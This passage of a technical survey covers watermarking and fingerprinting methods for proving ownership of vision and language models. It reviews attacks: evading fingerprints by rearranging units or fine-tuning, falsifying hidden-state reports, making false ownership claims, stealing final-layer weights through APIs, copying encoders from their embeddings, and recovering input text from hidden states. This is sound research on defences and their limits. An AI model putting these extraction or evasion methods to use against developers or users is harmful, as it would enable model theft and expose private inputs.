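ActiveMark (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025), a method designed for general-purpose vision models, also depends on choosing the right layer. In these models, a few activations become far larger than the rest from some layer onwards, and they strongly influence the layers that follow. To find that layer, Chistyakova and Pautov ran 100 images through each model and averaged the five largest activations at every layer. This average jumped at layer 12 in CLIP and layer 18 in DINOv2, two widely used vision models.

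The owner assigns a random 32-bit message to each of 1,000 images. A small encoder network combines an image's message with one channel of the hidden state at the chosen layer, and its output replaces that channel. The model's later layers process the altered state, and a small decoder network reads 32 bits from the final output. The owner trains the encoder, the decoder and the later layers together, with a loss that penalises wrong bits and any change in the model's normal output.

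The choice of layer made a large difference. After fine-tuning CLIP to outline objects in images, Chistyakova and Pautov recovered the message with at most four errors for 98 percent of images when they had planted it in layer 12, but for no images when they had planted it in layer 11. Large activations can't fully explain this, because the rate was only 61 percent for layer 14 and zero for the last layer.

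With DINOv2 as the source, they compared ActiveMark with two fingerprinting methods for image classifiers. ActiveMark's detection rate is the share of the 1,000 images whose message the decoder recovers closely enough:

| Suspect model | ActiveMark's detection rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to classify images, three versions | 84%, 99.8% and 100% |
| Fine-tuned to outline objects | 99% |
| 20% of weights removed | 100% |
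| 40% of weights removed | 49.5% |
| Two models without the mark | 0% |

The better of the two fingerprinting methods detected at most 70 percent after fine-tuning and 9 percent after the heavier pruning. ActiveMark took 35 minutes to apply on one graphics processor.

The coin-toss calculation doesn't apply to ActiveMark. During a check, the encoder writes the message anew into the suspect model's hidden state, and the test is whether the owner's decoder can still read it after the model's later layers have processed it. An unrelated model might preserve some of the message, so its bits won't necessarily match half the time.

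Chistyakova and Pautov instead estimate the matching rates from sample models. They calculate that an unrelated model has at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on more than 600 of the 1,000 images, and a copy has about a 1 in a million chance of passing on fewer than 750. For both figures, they treat the images as independent trials, which is hard to accept because a change to the model affects all the images at once. For example, the copy with 40 percent of its weights removed passed on only 495 images, which should almost never happen if the estimate covers copies like it and allows the same number of errors.

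### Tying bits to facts in a language model

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to large language models. For each bit, the owner picks a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The owner also draws two random vectors at right angles, one for 0 and one for 1, and edits the weights so that the hidden state for "Paris" at a chosen layer points towards the vector for the right bit, while the model still answers "France". The verifier reads the bit by checking which vector the hidden state is closer to. Someone who fine-tunes a stolen copy will want to keep its knowledge of such facts, and Dai and colleagues argue that this tends to preserve the signature too.

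In tests on six models that underwent fine-tuning, distillation, quantization and merging, the average bit error rate was 0.95 percent when the hidden states were accessible. By default the attacks targeted only layers 5 to 10, but other tests included attackers who knew more about the scheme.

Dai and colleagues recommend accepting only an exact match, which gives a 64-bit message a false-match rate of 2⁻⁶⁴. This rule seems too strict. If errors occurred independently at the average rate, all 64 bits would be right only about 54 percent of the time, so the owner would miss nearly half the copies. Allowing five errors would catch almost all of them and raise the false-match rate to only 1 in 2.2 trillion. Dai and colleagues also suggest error-correcting codes, which would have a similar effect.

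### Rearranged units can hide the message

Most of these methods read particular activations in a particular order. If someone swaps the second and third units in the DeepSigns example and adjusts the surrounding weights, the model's outputs stay the same, but the class average becomes (2, 3, 1). The owner then reads 0111 instead of 1001, so three of the four bits are wrong.

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, showed how general the weakness is. They altered the internal structure of marked models without changing their outputs, using no training data and no knowledge of the marks. All nine published schemes they tested failed. DeepSigns' bit error rate rose from 0 to 48 percent. The error rate of Lim and colleagues' scheme rose to between 53 and 57 percent, although they had put their message in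 the hidden state partly because reordering could scramble a message in the weights. The message may still be there in some sense after such a change, but the verifier can no longer locate it.

The usual defence is to put the units back in order before reading the message. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) proposed a way to do this, and *Find the Lady* (2023) describes another. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) does the same for a mark in a language model's weights, by matching each weight vector to the most similar one in the original. Another defence is to use features that reordering doesn't disturb. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) hides the message in certain frequency components of an image model's filters, and reports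 100 percent detection after random reordering.

Adding or splitting units is harder to undo. Yan and colleagues could remove the extra units, but they needed the original model, which an owner will usually have kept, to recover the messages. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, recovered them without the original. Their method, CANON, runs probe inputs through the suspect model to find redundant units, merges them and corrects every later layer that uses their output. It restored the messages in all their tests, but these were on convolutional image models. CANON doesn't carry its corrections through attention layers, so the result can't simply be extended to language models.

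Realigning a suspect model with the original also undermines the false-match calculation. If the verifier pairs each unit of an unrelated model with the most similar unit in the original, the unrelated model's averages move closer to the original's, and its bits may match the message more than half the time. The verifier would then have to realign many unrelated models in the same way and count their matching bits, which again requires a large sample.

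## Evasion, false reports and false claims

Reordering a model's units scrambles many planted signatures, but it hardly affects scores that compare hidden states. Tang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They reordered the MLP units, the attention dimensions and the activations of the hidden state, and adjusted the surrounding weights so that the outputs stayed the same. With all three reorderings at once, the copies had these scores against their originals:

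| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PCS (all weights) | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| ICS (combinations of weights) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CREF | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AttnDiff | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| TrFP | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Reordering inside an MLP or an attention module cancels out before the layer produces its output, so the hidden states between layers don't change. Reordering the hidden state does change them, but CKA and TrFP don't depend on the order of the activations. The scores fall slightly short of 1, probably because of rounding, since the models ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

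The ICS score also didn't change, although the REEF paper had reported that reordering cut it to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B. This supports the suspicion that the earlier experiment didn't produce a working disguised model. However, Zhu and colleagues found other ways to rewrite a model's weights that preserve its outputs and hide a copy from HuRef's scores, including ICS, though not from their own gate-and-up test.

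Rescaling has had less scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues multiplied weights and hidden states by 0.8 and got a REEF score of exactly 1, as the formula always gives for a uniform factor. Neither team tried stretching some activations more than others, which can lower the score.

### Retraining single layers

A more determined thief could replace parts of the model. Zhu and colleagues did this to challenge the gate-and-up test, retraining the MLPs of Vicuna-1.5-7B one at a time. Each replacement had twice as many hidden units as the original and was trained on random inputs for 10,000 steps.

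The researchers chose this experiment because they couldn't list every change that preserves a model's outputs. They conjecture that if a disguised version of an MLP could fool the test, training from scratch would be as likely to produce that version as one close to the original. All 32 replacements stayed detectable, which suggests that such disguises are rare or hard to reach. The result doesn't rule out someone constructing one deliberately. Each trial also replaced only one MLP and left the other 31 unchanged.

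The verifier can use the same trick. The gate-and-up test needs gated MLPs, which older designs such as GPT-2 lack, so Zhu and colleagues trained a gated MLP to imitate the ordinary one in each model and compared the two imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it gave a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor gave 0.36. An operator who swaps one type of MLP for another therefore can't be sure of escaping the test.

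### Training against the fingerprint

Someone who knows how a check works can also fine-tune a copy to lower the copy's score. Zhang and colleagues argue that this won't defeat REEF, because a language model's abilities depend on the same hidden states that REEF compares. They tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with a dataset of restaurant descriptions. When the training loss combined the writing task with a penalty for resembling the original model, the similarity REEF measured didn't fall at any penalty weight they tried, from 0.5 to 3. When they trained on the penalty alone, the hidden states moved away from the original's, but the model answered everything with strings like "and and and".

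This is a weak test. The penalty was the CKA between the two models' raw output scores, whereas REEF compares hidden states in the middle of the model. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The paper gives no similarity scores for either experiment, and a useful attack might lie in the wide untested range between a penalty weight of 3 and no writing task at all. The argument behind the claim is also doubtful, because in the small example earlier, stretching one activation tenfold cut the CKA to 0.28 without destroying any information.

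Tang and colleagues attacked their own method, TrFP, more directly. They fine-tuned Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and added the TrFP similarity to the loss. They assumed the attacker knew everything about TrFP except the owner's probes, which were 200 texts from ToxiGen. The attacker therefore measured the similarity on 200 substitute texts from TruthfulQA.

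The similarity quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible score, on the attacker's own probes, but it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the owner's private probes. Putting more weight on evasion mainly damaged the model. For Falcon3-7B, doubling the weight from 5 to 10 barely lowered the score on the private probes further, but made the model much worse at ordinary tasks.

Protection here depended almost entirely on keeping the probes secret, and their source was easy to guess. ToxiGen is public, and the TrFP paper names it as the default source of probes. An attacker who trained on ToxiGen, or on thousands of texts from many collections, might have lowered the private score much further. Tang and colleagues say that stronger attacks remain to be studied. A careful attacker would also keep the score well above −1, because unrelated models average about 0.25 on TrFP and a score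 near −1 would look like tampering.

### False hidden states

All these attacks change the model but don't falsify the measurements. An operator who runs the suspect model could instead leave it unchanged and report false measurements to the verifier.

Published tests almost never consider that the reported hidden states could be false, because the researchers download open models and run them themselves. In TrFP's threat model, for example, the attacker knows the full algorithm and can retrain the copy, but the owner still reads the copy's true hidden states. That assumption is reasonable for open models. With a closed model, the operator would probably compute the hidden states and send them to the verifier.

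Falsifying such a file takes very little skill. Models A and B in the earlier example had the same four hidden states, but with two of them swapped between probes. An operator with an exact copy of A could therefore lower the CKA from 1 to 0.37 by swapping the hidden states recorded for two probes, and every number in the file would still be genuine.

With 200 probes, a thorough shuffle would bring debiased CKA close to zero. A score that low might arouse suspicion, since the unrelated base models that Tang and colleagues compared scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The operator would be safer running the probes through an unrelated public model and submitting those hidden states, which would produce a real score for an unrelated model.

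Even if the operator hands over weights, they could be the wrong ones, so the verifier would need to check that they reproduce the outputs of the service customers use. If the weights must stay secret, the verifier needs some other assurance, such as a cryptographic proof, that the hidden states are genuine.

Research on output checks has taken dishonest operators more seriously. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a thief has the stolen weights, offers the model as a paid service and can edit any reply before sending it. The thief may also tell other thieves what it learns in one dispute. A judge sees only the replies, and a trusted registration authority holds the owner's records.

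iSeal is a planted signature. The authority generates a secret key, which determines a small encoder network that turns ordinary sentences into coded input. The owner trains the model to recover the sentences from the code. In a dispute, the judge encodes a sentence, sends it to the suspect service and checks whether the reply resembles the original. The judge doesn't require an exact match, and the model's replies include an error-correcting code, so a thief has to do more than change a few words.

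In tests on 12 language models, iSeal identified the marked model every time, including after the researchers deleted, added or replaced words in the replies. Two earlier methods, which looked for an exact reply, did much worse. iSeal protects against edited replies, but no error-correcting code can recover a signature from a reply that another model wrote. Because iSeal's coded inputs don't look like normal language, an operator might be able to recognise them and send them to a different model.

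Xiong and colleagues rate REEF as lacking robustness during verification, although they didn't test it. The rating seems fair for a closed model, where the operator can falsify a hidden-state check even more easily than an output check. A judge can check outputs by querying a public service while posing as an ordinary customer, so the operator may not know which replies to falsify. Ordinary customers don't ask for hidden states, so the operator would recognize a request for them as a check.

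### Accusing an innocent developer

The claimant may be the dishonest party. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, examined checks in which a judge feeds chosen inputs to an image classifier and looks for particular wrong answers that only the owner's model and its copies should give.

A dishonest claimant can choose inputs that fool independent models as well as its own. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the same changes often work on other classifiers trained for the same task. The claimant needs only its own model and similar training data, so it can prepare the evidence before the victim's model exists. Liu and colleagues showed that 16 published schemes fit the pattern they attacked. They tested their attack on several of these schemes in realistic settings and succeeded against each one, including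 with false claims against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition.

One of these schemes requires the owner to train some independent models and select inputs that those models don't respond to. The attacker skips that step, and the judge can't tell because they see only the finished inputs.

A claimant could similarly choose the texts and layers that give a high CKA score. With a threshold of 0.5, whether Mistral-7B looks like a copy of Llama-2-7B depends on whether the test uses TruthfulQA or film reviews. Two 32-layer models also have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, and a claimant could report only the highest score.

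Deliberately chosen probes could be worse. Suppose half of them are French recipes and half are Python programs, and this difference accounts for half the variation in each model's hidden states. Suppose the other half of the variation is spread evenly over ten directions and is unrelated between the models. With many probes, debiased CKA would be about 1/(1 + 1/10), or 0.91, even though the models share only the ability to tell recipes from programs. This is an illustration, and none of the attacks in these papers used hidden states, but it shows that debiasing doesn't protect against probes chosen to raise the score. Running the same probes through several unrelated models would reveal the problem, because those models would score high too.

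The threshold can also favour one side. Liu and colleagues describe three ways for a judge to set it:

- The judge can take the highest score among independent models. This gives a low threshold, which catches most copies but makes false claims easier.
- The judge can take the lowest score among known copies. This gives a high threshold, which makes false claims harder but lets a thief escape by altering the copy a little.
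- The judge can average the scores of both groups, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible choice in practice.

Whichever threshold the judge chooses, they say, the judge should set it before receiving any claims and apply it to all of them. The average is a compromise between two kinds of error and does not guarantee a low rate of either. A higher threshold seems easier to justify for an accusation that could ruin a company.

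### FIT-Print's fixed target

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, made false claims with pictures that were unusually easy to classify. They adjusted each picture so that their own classifier became more confident of the right answer. Other classifiers then became more confident too, so their outputs moved closer together. The table shows the average distance from the claimant's model under three existing fingerprinting methods:

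| Method and pictures | Independent models, before | Independent models, after | Real copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable. The evidence is clearest for ModelDiff, where the attack left independent models closer to the claimant's model than real copies were. With Zest, the independent models moved much closer but were still further away than the copies. SAC could hardly separate independent dog classifiers from copies even before the attack.

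They blame the freedom to register any inputs on which two models happen to agree. In FIT-Print, the owner must instead choose a target in advance, such as a 16 × 16 black-and-white logo, which gives 256 bits. The owner then adjusts a set of pictures until the model's responses encode the logo. In one version, each bit depends on whether the model's outputs for a picture before and after the adjustment have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92.

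The verifier runs the registered pictures through the suspect model and counts the wrong bits. It allows up to 80 wrong bits out of 256, because random bits would have that few errors less than once in a billion tries. FIT-Print recognised every copy, including fine-tuned and pruned ones, and had no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. But those comparisons used altered versions of only four source models, so they provide little evidence about rare errors.

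The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes random test pictures, but a dishonest claimant would optimise them. Shao and colleagues simulated a claimant who tuned the pictures to produce the logo on independent models as well as on its own. The error rates on the independent models hardly changed. This is encouraging, since making many models agree on 256 chosen bits should be much harder than making them agree on any output at all. But the evidence is experimental and limited to small image classifiers, and a cleverer attack could still succeed.

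CKA has no such target. It measures only how similarly two models arrange the probes, so a claimant can look for probes that most models arrange alike. A hidden-state check therefore must restrict the choice of probes another way. iSeal has the registration authority choose them. For CKA, a judge could draw texts at random from an agreed collection and run control models on them.

### Dated commitments

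CKA can't show which model came first, so an owner also needs evidence of priority, which a dated commitment can help provide. The owner combines the model file with a long random number and computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if any of the input changes. The owner then publishes the hash somewhere that records the date. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model. If the owner later shows a judge the file and the random number, the judge can recompute the hash and confirm that the file existed on that date.

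The owner should make a dated commitment to both the model and the probes. An owner who dated only the model could search for incriminating probes after seeing the suspect, and a claimant who dated only the probes could later fine-tune the suspect and present the result as its own older model. Liu and colleagues include the claimant's identity, the model, the test inputs and the expected answers in one commitment. For a CKA check, the commitment should also include the layer, the token position, the formula and the threshold, since each can change the verdict.

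A dated commitment can't stop the false claims that Liu and colleagues describe, because the claimant prepares the evidence in advance. But under their rules, an accusation can succeed only if the claimant's commitment is older than any made by the suspect model's developer. Developers can therefore protect themselves by committing to their own models early.

A registration date shows that someone had the model by that date, not that they created it. Someone who steals an unreleased model and registers it first will have the earlier date. Even without theft, if two companies fine-tune the same public model, the one that registered first may appear to be the source of the other's work.

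### Private probes wear out

An owner can commit to probe texts without revealing them, but the commitment only helps if someone eventually reveals the texts. An accused developer will want to see them to check that they weren't chosen to favor the owner. If the developer computes the hidden states itself, it needs the texts before the comparison can begin.

Once the operator has the probes, it could train the model on those texts to lower the score, as in the attack on TrFP. To prevent this within a single dispute, the operator should commit to the suspect model before the owner opens the probes. Any later retraining would then produce a model that doesn't match the commitment.

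That doesn't help in the next dispute, because the operator can retrain for its next release or pass the probes to others who hold copies. Xiong and colleagues simulated this collusion by using a disclosed prompt and reply to train the signature out of a model. The success rates of earlier methods fell sharply within the first few rounds, while iSeal's held up. iSeal's judge also uses a new sentence for each dispute, and the secret encoder makes it hard to work out the remaining inputs from those already seen.

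Ordinary text probes don't rely on a secret encoder. An owner could commit to ten sets of 200 texts separately and open one set per dispute, keeping the rest hidden. But if all ten came from ToxiGen, an operator could learn from the first set what kind of text to train on. Sets from different collections would reveal less, although each would need its own threshold and scores from unrelated models.

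## What disclosed hidden states reveal about a model

A company that releases hidden states to show that it did not copy another model also gives the recipient information about its own. A competitor might be able to reconstruct some of the weights, train an imitation or recover the texts that went into the model, depending on what the company releases. Almost all the evidence comes from research on model theft and user privacy, so applying it to ownership disputes is an inference. The exceptions are two ownership checks, one that uses output probabilities and one for image encoders.

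### Inputs and outputs of a linear layer

The most revealing thing an operator could release is a set of matching inputs and outputs for a linear layer, which simply multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. If the layer has n inputs, a recipient can write n input vectors as the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX. As long as no input is a combination of the others, X has an inverse, and

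W = YX⁻¹.

The n pairs therefore determine every weight exactly. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, one extra pair is enough to find the constants too.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The layer turns (1, 1) into (3, 2), and (1, −1) into (1, −4). A recipient who knows only these two pairs can work out W. Adding them shows that the layer turns (2, 0) into (4, −2), so the first column of W is (2, −1). Subtracting them shows that it turns (0, 2) into (2, 6), so the second column is (1, 3). With the first pair alone, the recipient would know only that the weights in the first row add up to 3 and those in the second row to 2.

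In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 200 probes span at most 200 of the 4,096 input directions, or about 5 percent. The recipient can predict the layer's output for any combination of those probes but knows nothing about the remaining directions.

The known 5 percent could account for much of what the layer does with ordinary text, because hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions. The 5 percent figure also assumes one hidden state per text. If the operator released the state for every token, 200 texts of 21 tokens would give 4,200 pairs, which in principle could be enough to recover the whole layer. In practice, rounding errors would make the recovered weights inaccurate in directions where the states hardly vary.

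The inputs and outputs of a complete transformer layer reveal less. Attention mixes in earlier tokens, and the MLP applies a nonlinear function between its matrices, so the recipient can't find the weights by inverting a matrix. The recipient could still train a substitute, as Zhu and colleagues did for each MLP of Vicuna-1.5-7B, but that took 10,000 training steps.

The gate-and-up test requires a more dangerous disclosure than CKA does. The gate and up activations are the outputs of two linear layers that share an input. An operator who released these activations and the MLP's input for 4,096 independent tokens would reveal the weights of both layers.

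States from a single layer are safer because the recipient sees only outputs. The recipient may know the texts, but all the earlier layers lie between the texts and the states. The state before the first layer is an exception. In models such as Llama, it is the token's row in a table of weights, so releasing it means releasing those weights. TrFP uses this state to calculate distances, and an operator could protect those weights by releasing only the distances.

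### The final layer and output probabilities

The last layer of a language model is a linear function that turns the final hidden state into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. An operator who released final hidden states and also sold access to output probabilities would supply matching inputs and outputs for this layer.

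Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered most of the information in this layer without seeing any hidden states. Their attack works because a model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its hidden state has activations. If the state has h activations, every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of weights. The attacker sends random prompts, collects the logits and counts how many lists are independent. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, the width of its hidden state.

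Commercial interfaces didn't show all the logits. OpenAI's returned only the five most probable tokens, but it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to move four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

The same data gives the weight matrix itself, except that an unknown h × h matrix multiplies it. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested the attack on five of its models:

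| Model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Recovering the full matrix for ada took fewer than 20 million queries, and the weights were nearly identical to the real ones after alignment.

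This is a small part of a model, about 2 percent of the weights in Llama-2-7B (a 32,000 × 4,096 matrix), and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. But an attacker who also had 4,096 independent final hidden states and their logits could solve for the unknown matrix and get the exact weights. An operator therefore has good reason to choose a middle layer for an ownership check, as REEF does.

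Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. From nearly 6,000 outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate. OpenAI had asked Carlini's team not to publish the number, so their paper can't be used to check this guess.

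OpenAI and Google, the two companies whose interfaces were vulnerable, changed them to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues would prefer that providers keep the access in place, because the space of a model's possible outputs works as a signature. An output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. Customers could use this to detect unannounced updates, and an auditor could catch a company selling an open model behind a hidden prompt. They acknowledge, however, that the company could avoid detection with a little fine-tuning.

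Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, turned the signature into an ownership check that tolerates some fine-tuning. The owner keeps its final weight matrix secret, collects outputs from the suspect model and counts how many dimensions those outputs add to the space the matrix spans. Their source model, Gemma, had a width of 2,048. Fine-tuning with a LoRA update of rank 64 can add at most 64 dimensions to that space, while an unrelated model of the same width and vocabulary would normally add close to 2,048.

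To count the dimensions in this check, the owner needs enough outputs to cover the suspect model's output space. The same outputs also reveal the suspect's width and its final weights up to the unknown matrix, even if it turns out not to be derived from the owner's model.

### An ellipse that is hard to copy

Outputs also satisfy a stricter constraint, which *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) proposes as a better signature. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, so the states lie on a sphere. The final layer rotates and stretches this sphere, so the outputs lie on an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Knowing the ellipse would narrow the unknown matrix in Carlini's attack to a rotation.

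Finding it is much harder than finding the width. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown parameters, so an attacker needs about that many outputs, which is 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. The time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of d. The researchers recovered one from a model with a width of 64, then estimated the effort for larger models:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of outputs | Fitting time |
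|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | About $151,000 | Not given |
| Llama-3-70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | About $16.5 million (hypothetical) | 16,000 years |

The times are extrapolations from dimensions of 256 or less on 64 processors, and a better algorithm could shorten them drastically. Finlayson and colleagues claim only that no known method makes forgery practical.

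They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could then confirm that a disputed output came from the provider's model without seeing the prompt or the rest of the weights. This would be useful against an operator who reports false outputs. It wouldn't identify derivatives, because changing the model's parameters can change the ellipse. The provider would also need to trust the third party with most of the information in the final layer, which the ellipse contains. The method also needs log-probabilities. By the time of the paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a few models.

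### Copying an encoder from its representations

A competitor may not need a model's weights if it can train another model to behave the same way. The clearest evidence comes from encoders, which take an image or text and return a list of numbers, called an embedding, that customers use for search or classification. A thief can send an encoder many inputs and train its own model to return the same embeddings.

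*Can't Steal?* (2022) describes this kind of attack on image encoders. The target was trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and the attacker used a different set. On a CIFAR10 classification task, the copy agreed with the original 84 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a copy made by a conventional attack. *StolenEncoder* (2022) presents an earlier attack that uses altered versions of the same images to reduce the number of queries.

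Commercial text encoders can also be copied using their embeddings. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, trained copies on embeddings bought from companies including OpenAI and Cohere. For under $300, they matched the commercial models' effectiveness at retrieving documents. They could also combine several commercial models into one copy with shorter embeddings.

The ownership check in *StegGuard* (2023) assumes that a thief may have either stolen an image encoder's weights or trained a copy on its embeddings. The owner queries the suspect encoder with images and examines the embeddings it returns. The owner has to use few images, because the suspect encoder's operator might otherwise notice the check.

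Some defences are meant to recognise thieves by their queries. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) assumes that ordinary customers have a narrow task, so their embeddings cover a small part of the space, while a thief's embeddings cover much more of it. A judge who draws varied probes from a large collection might therefore look like a thief. Another defence is to add noise to the embeddings, and *BESA* (2025) presents an attack designed to recover the original embeddings from the altered ones.

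An ownership check that discloses one hidden state for each of 200 texts reveals much less than these services do. For a model with a width of 4,096, the check discloses 819,200 numbers, while Llama-2-7B has 6.7 billion weights. The thieves in these studies could also choose their inputs and keep sending queries. A competitor might still add the 200 hidden states to the training data for an imitation, but they probably wouldn't help much. Ongoing access to hidden states, for instance through a service that answers repeated ownership claims, would be closer to what the encoder studies describe.

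### What a Gram matrix gives away

The verifier doesn't need the hidden states themselves to compute CKA, only the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ. Releasing K hides less than one might expect. Any Gram matrix has an eigendecomposition K = UΛUᵀ, in which the columns of U are at right angles to one another and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. The recipient can compute

X′ = UΛ^(1/2),

and X′X′ᵀ = UΛUᵀ = K. Any other table of hidden states with the same Gram matrix differs from X′ only by a rotation or reflection, apart from columns of zeros. The recipient therefore knows the exact length of every hidden state and every distance and angle between them.

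For model A in the earlier example, the nonzero entries of Λ are 8 and 2. The formula gives the states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which happen to be the original states.

The rotation protects the weights because a recipient who doesn't know it can't tell which activation is which, and so can't feed the states into a later layer or solve for its weights. For 200 probes, the Gram matrix also has only 20,100 distinct entries, far fewer than the hidden states contain.

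But anyone with the probes can use a Gram matrix to compare the model with every public model, without asking the operator again. An operator who released the matrix to answer one accusation could end up revealing that its model derives from a different model than the one in the accusation. For a company in Cursor's position, with an undisclosed base model, that might be the most sensitive fact to reveal.

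### Adding up similarity scores

A single CKA score reveals very little, because a score rounded to three decimal places has only about a thousand possible values, or about 10 bits of information. A high score may expose the model's origin, which the check is meant to establish.

Repeated scores are another matter if the other side can choose what to compare. Suppose a dishonest claimant may submit any table of numbers as its own model's hidden states. It submits a table with a single activation per probe, set to 1 for probe i, −1 for probe j and 0 for the rest. The CKA formula then reduces to

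CKA = ‖x_i − x_j‖² / (2N),

where x_i and x_j are the suspect's hidden states for the two probes, and N is the square root of the sum of squared entries in the suspect's centred Gram matrix. N is the same for every query, so each score gives the distance between two hidden states on a common scale. With model A as the suspect, N is √68, and the score is 0.97 for the first and second probes and 0.30 for the first and third.

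With 200 probes there are 19,900 pairs, so after 19,900 queries the claimant would know all the distances and could calculate the centred Gram matrix up to an overall scale. This is an illustration that follows directly from the formula, not a published attack on an ownership check.

Returning only a verdict would slow such an attack but might not stop it. Carlini and colleagues could still recover logits from an interface that returned no probabilities, by adjusting the biases and observing which token ranked first, though this took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. A judge can prevent the attack on CKA more simply, by accepting hidden states only from a model the claimant has already committed to and by answering once per dispute.

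### Recovering texts from hidden states

Hidden states also contain information about the texts that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that when a developer trains a standard transformer from random weights in the usual way, the probability that two different texts produce exactly the same final state for their last token is zero. The paper also reports pairwise comparisons of 100,000 texts in several models, which found no two texts with the same state.

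The proof means a hidden state identifies its text, but an attacker still has to find the text. This is easy for someone who has the model's weights and the state for every token, because each state depends only on that token and earlier ones. The attacker tries tokens in the first position until one produces the disclosed state, keeps it, and moves on to the second. For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 6.4 million trials, whereas trying every possible text would take 128,000 to the power of 50.

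Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, used a language model to suggest likely tokens first, which cut the trials to about 100 per token. They tested the attack on 1,000 texts of up to 50 tokens, at six layers of two models. It perfectly recovered every text from Gemma-2-2B and at least 99.7 percent from Llama-3.1-8B, usually in about two minutes each. Reordering the hidden states gave almost no protection, and the researchers broke three published privacy schemes that relied on it.

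SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses gradients to decide which tokens to try. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test texts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average, and also worked on models with 4-bit weights. A similar attack on GPT-2 in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) recovered up to 97.5 percent of ten-token texts exactly. This attack was much slower than SIPIT, but it showed that an attacker can check a recovery without knowing the original text, because a wrong token produces a clear mismatch in the hidden states.

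Attackers can also recover input text from hidden states without the model's weights. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) considered an outside auditor who is allowed to read a model's hidden states for safety checks, which is close to a verifier's position. The auditor runs its own texts through the model and trains a second model to translate the hidden states back into text. For inputs of about 1,000 tokens, this attack reached an F1 score of 81.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. Another of their attacks, which uses the weights, scored 86.9 on a 4,112-token medical query, using the middle layer of Llama-3-8B.

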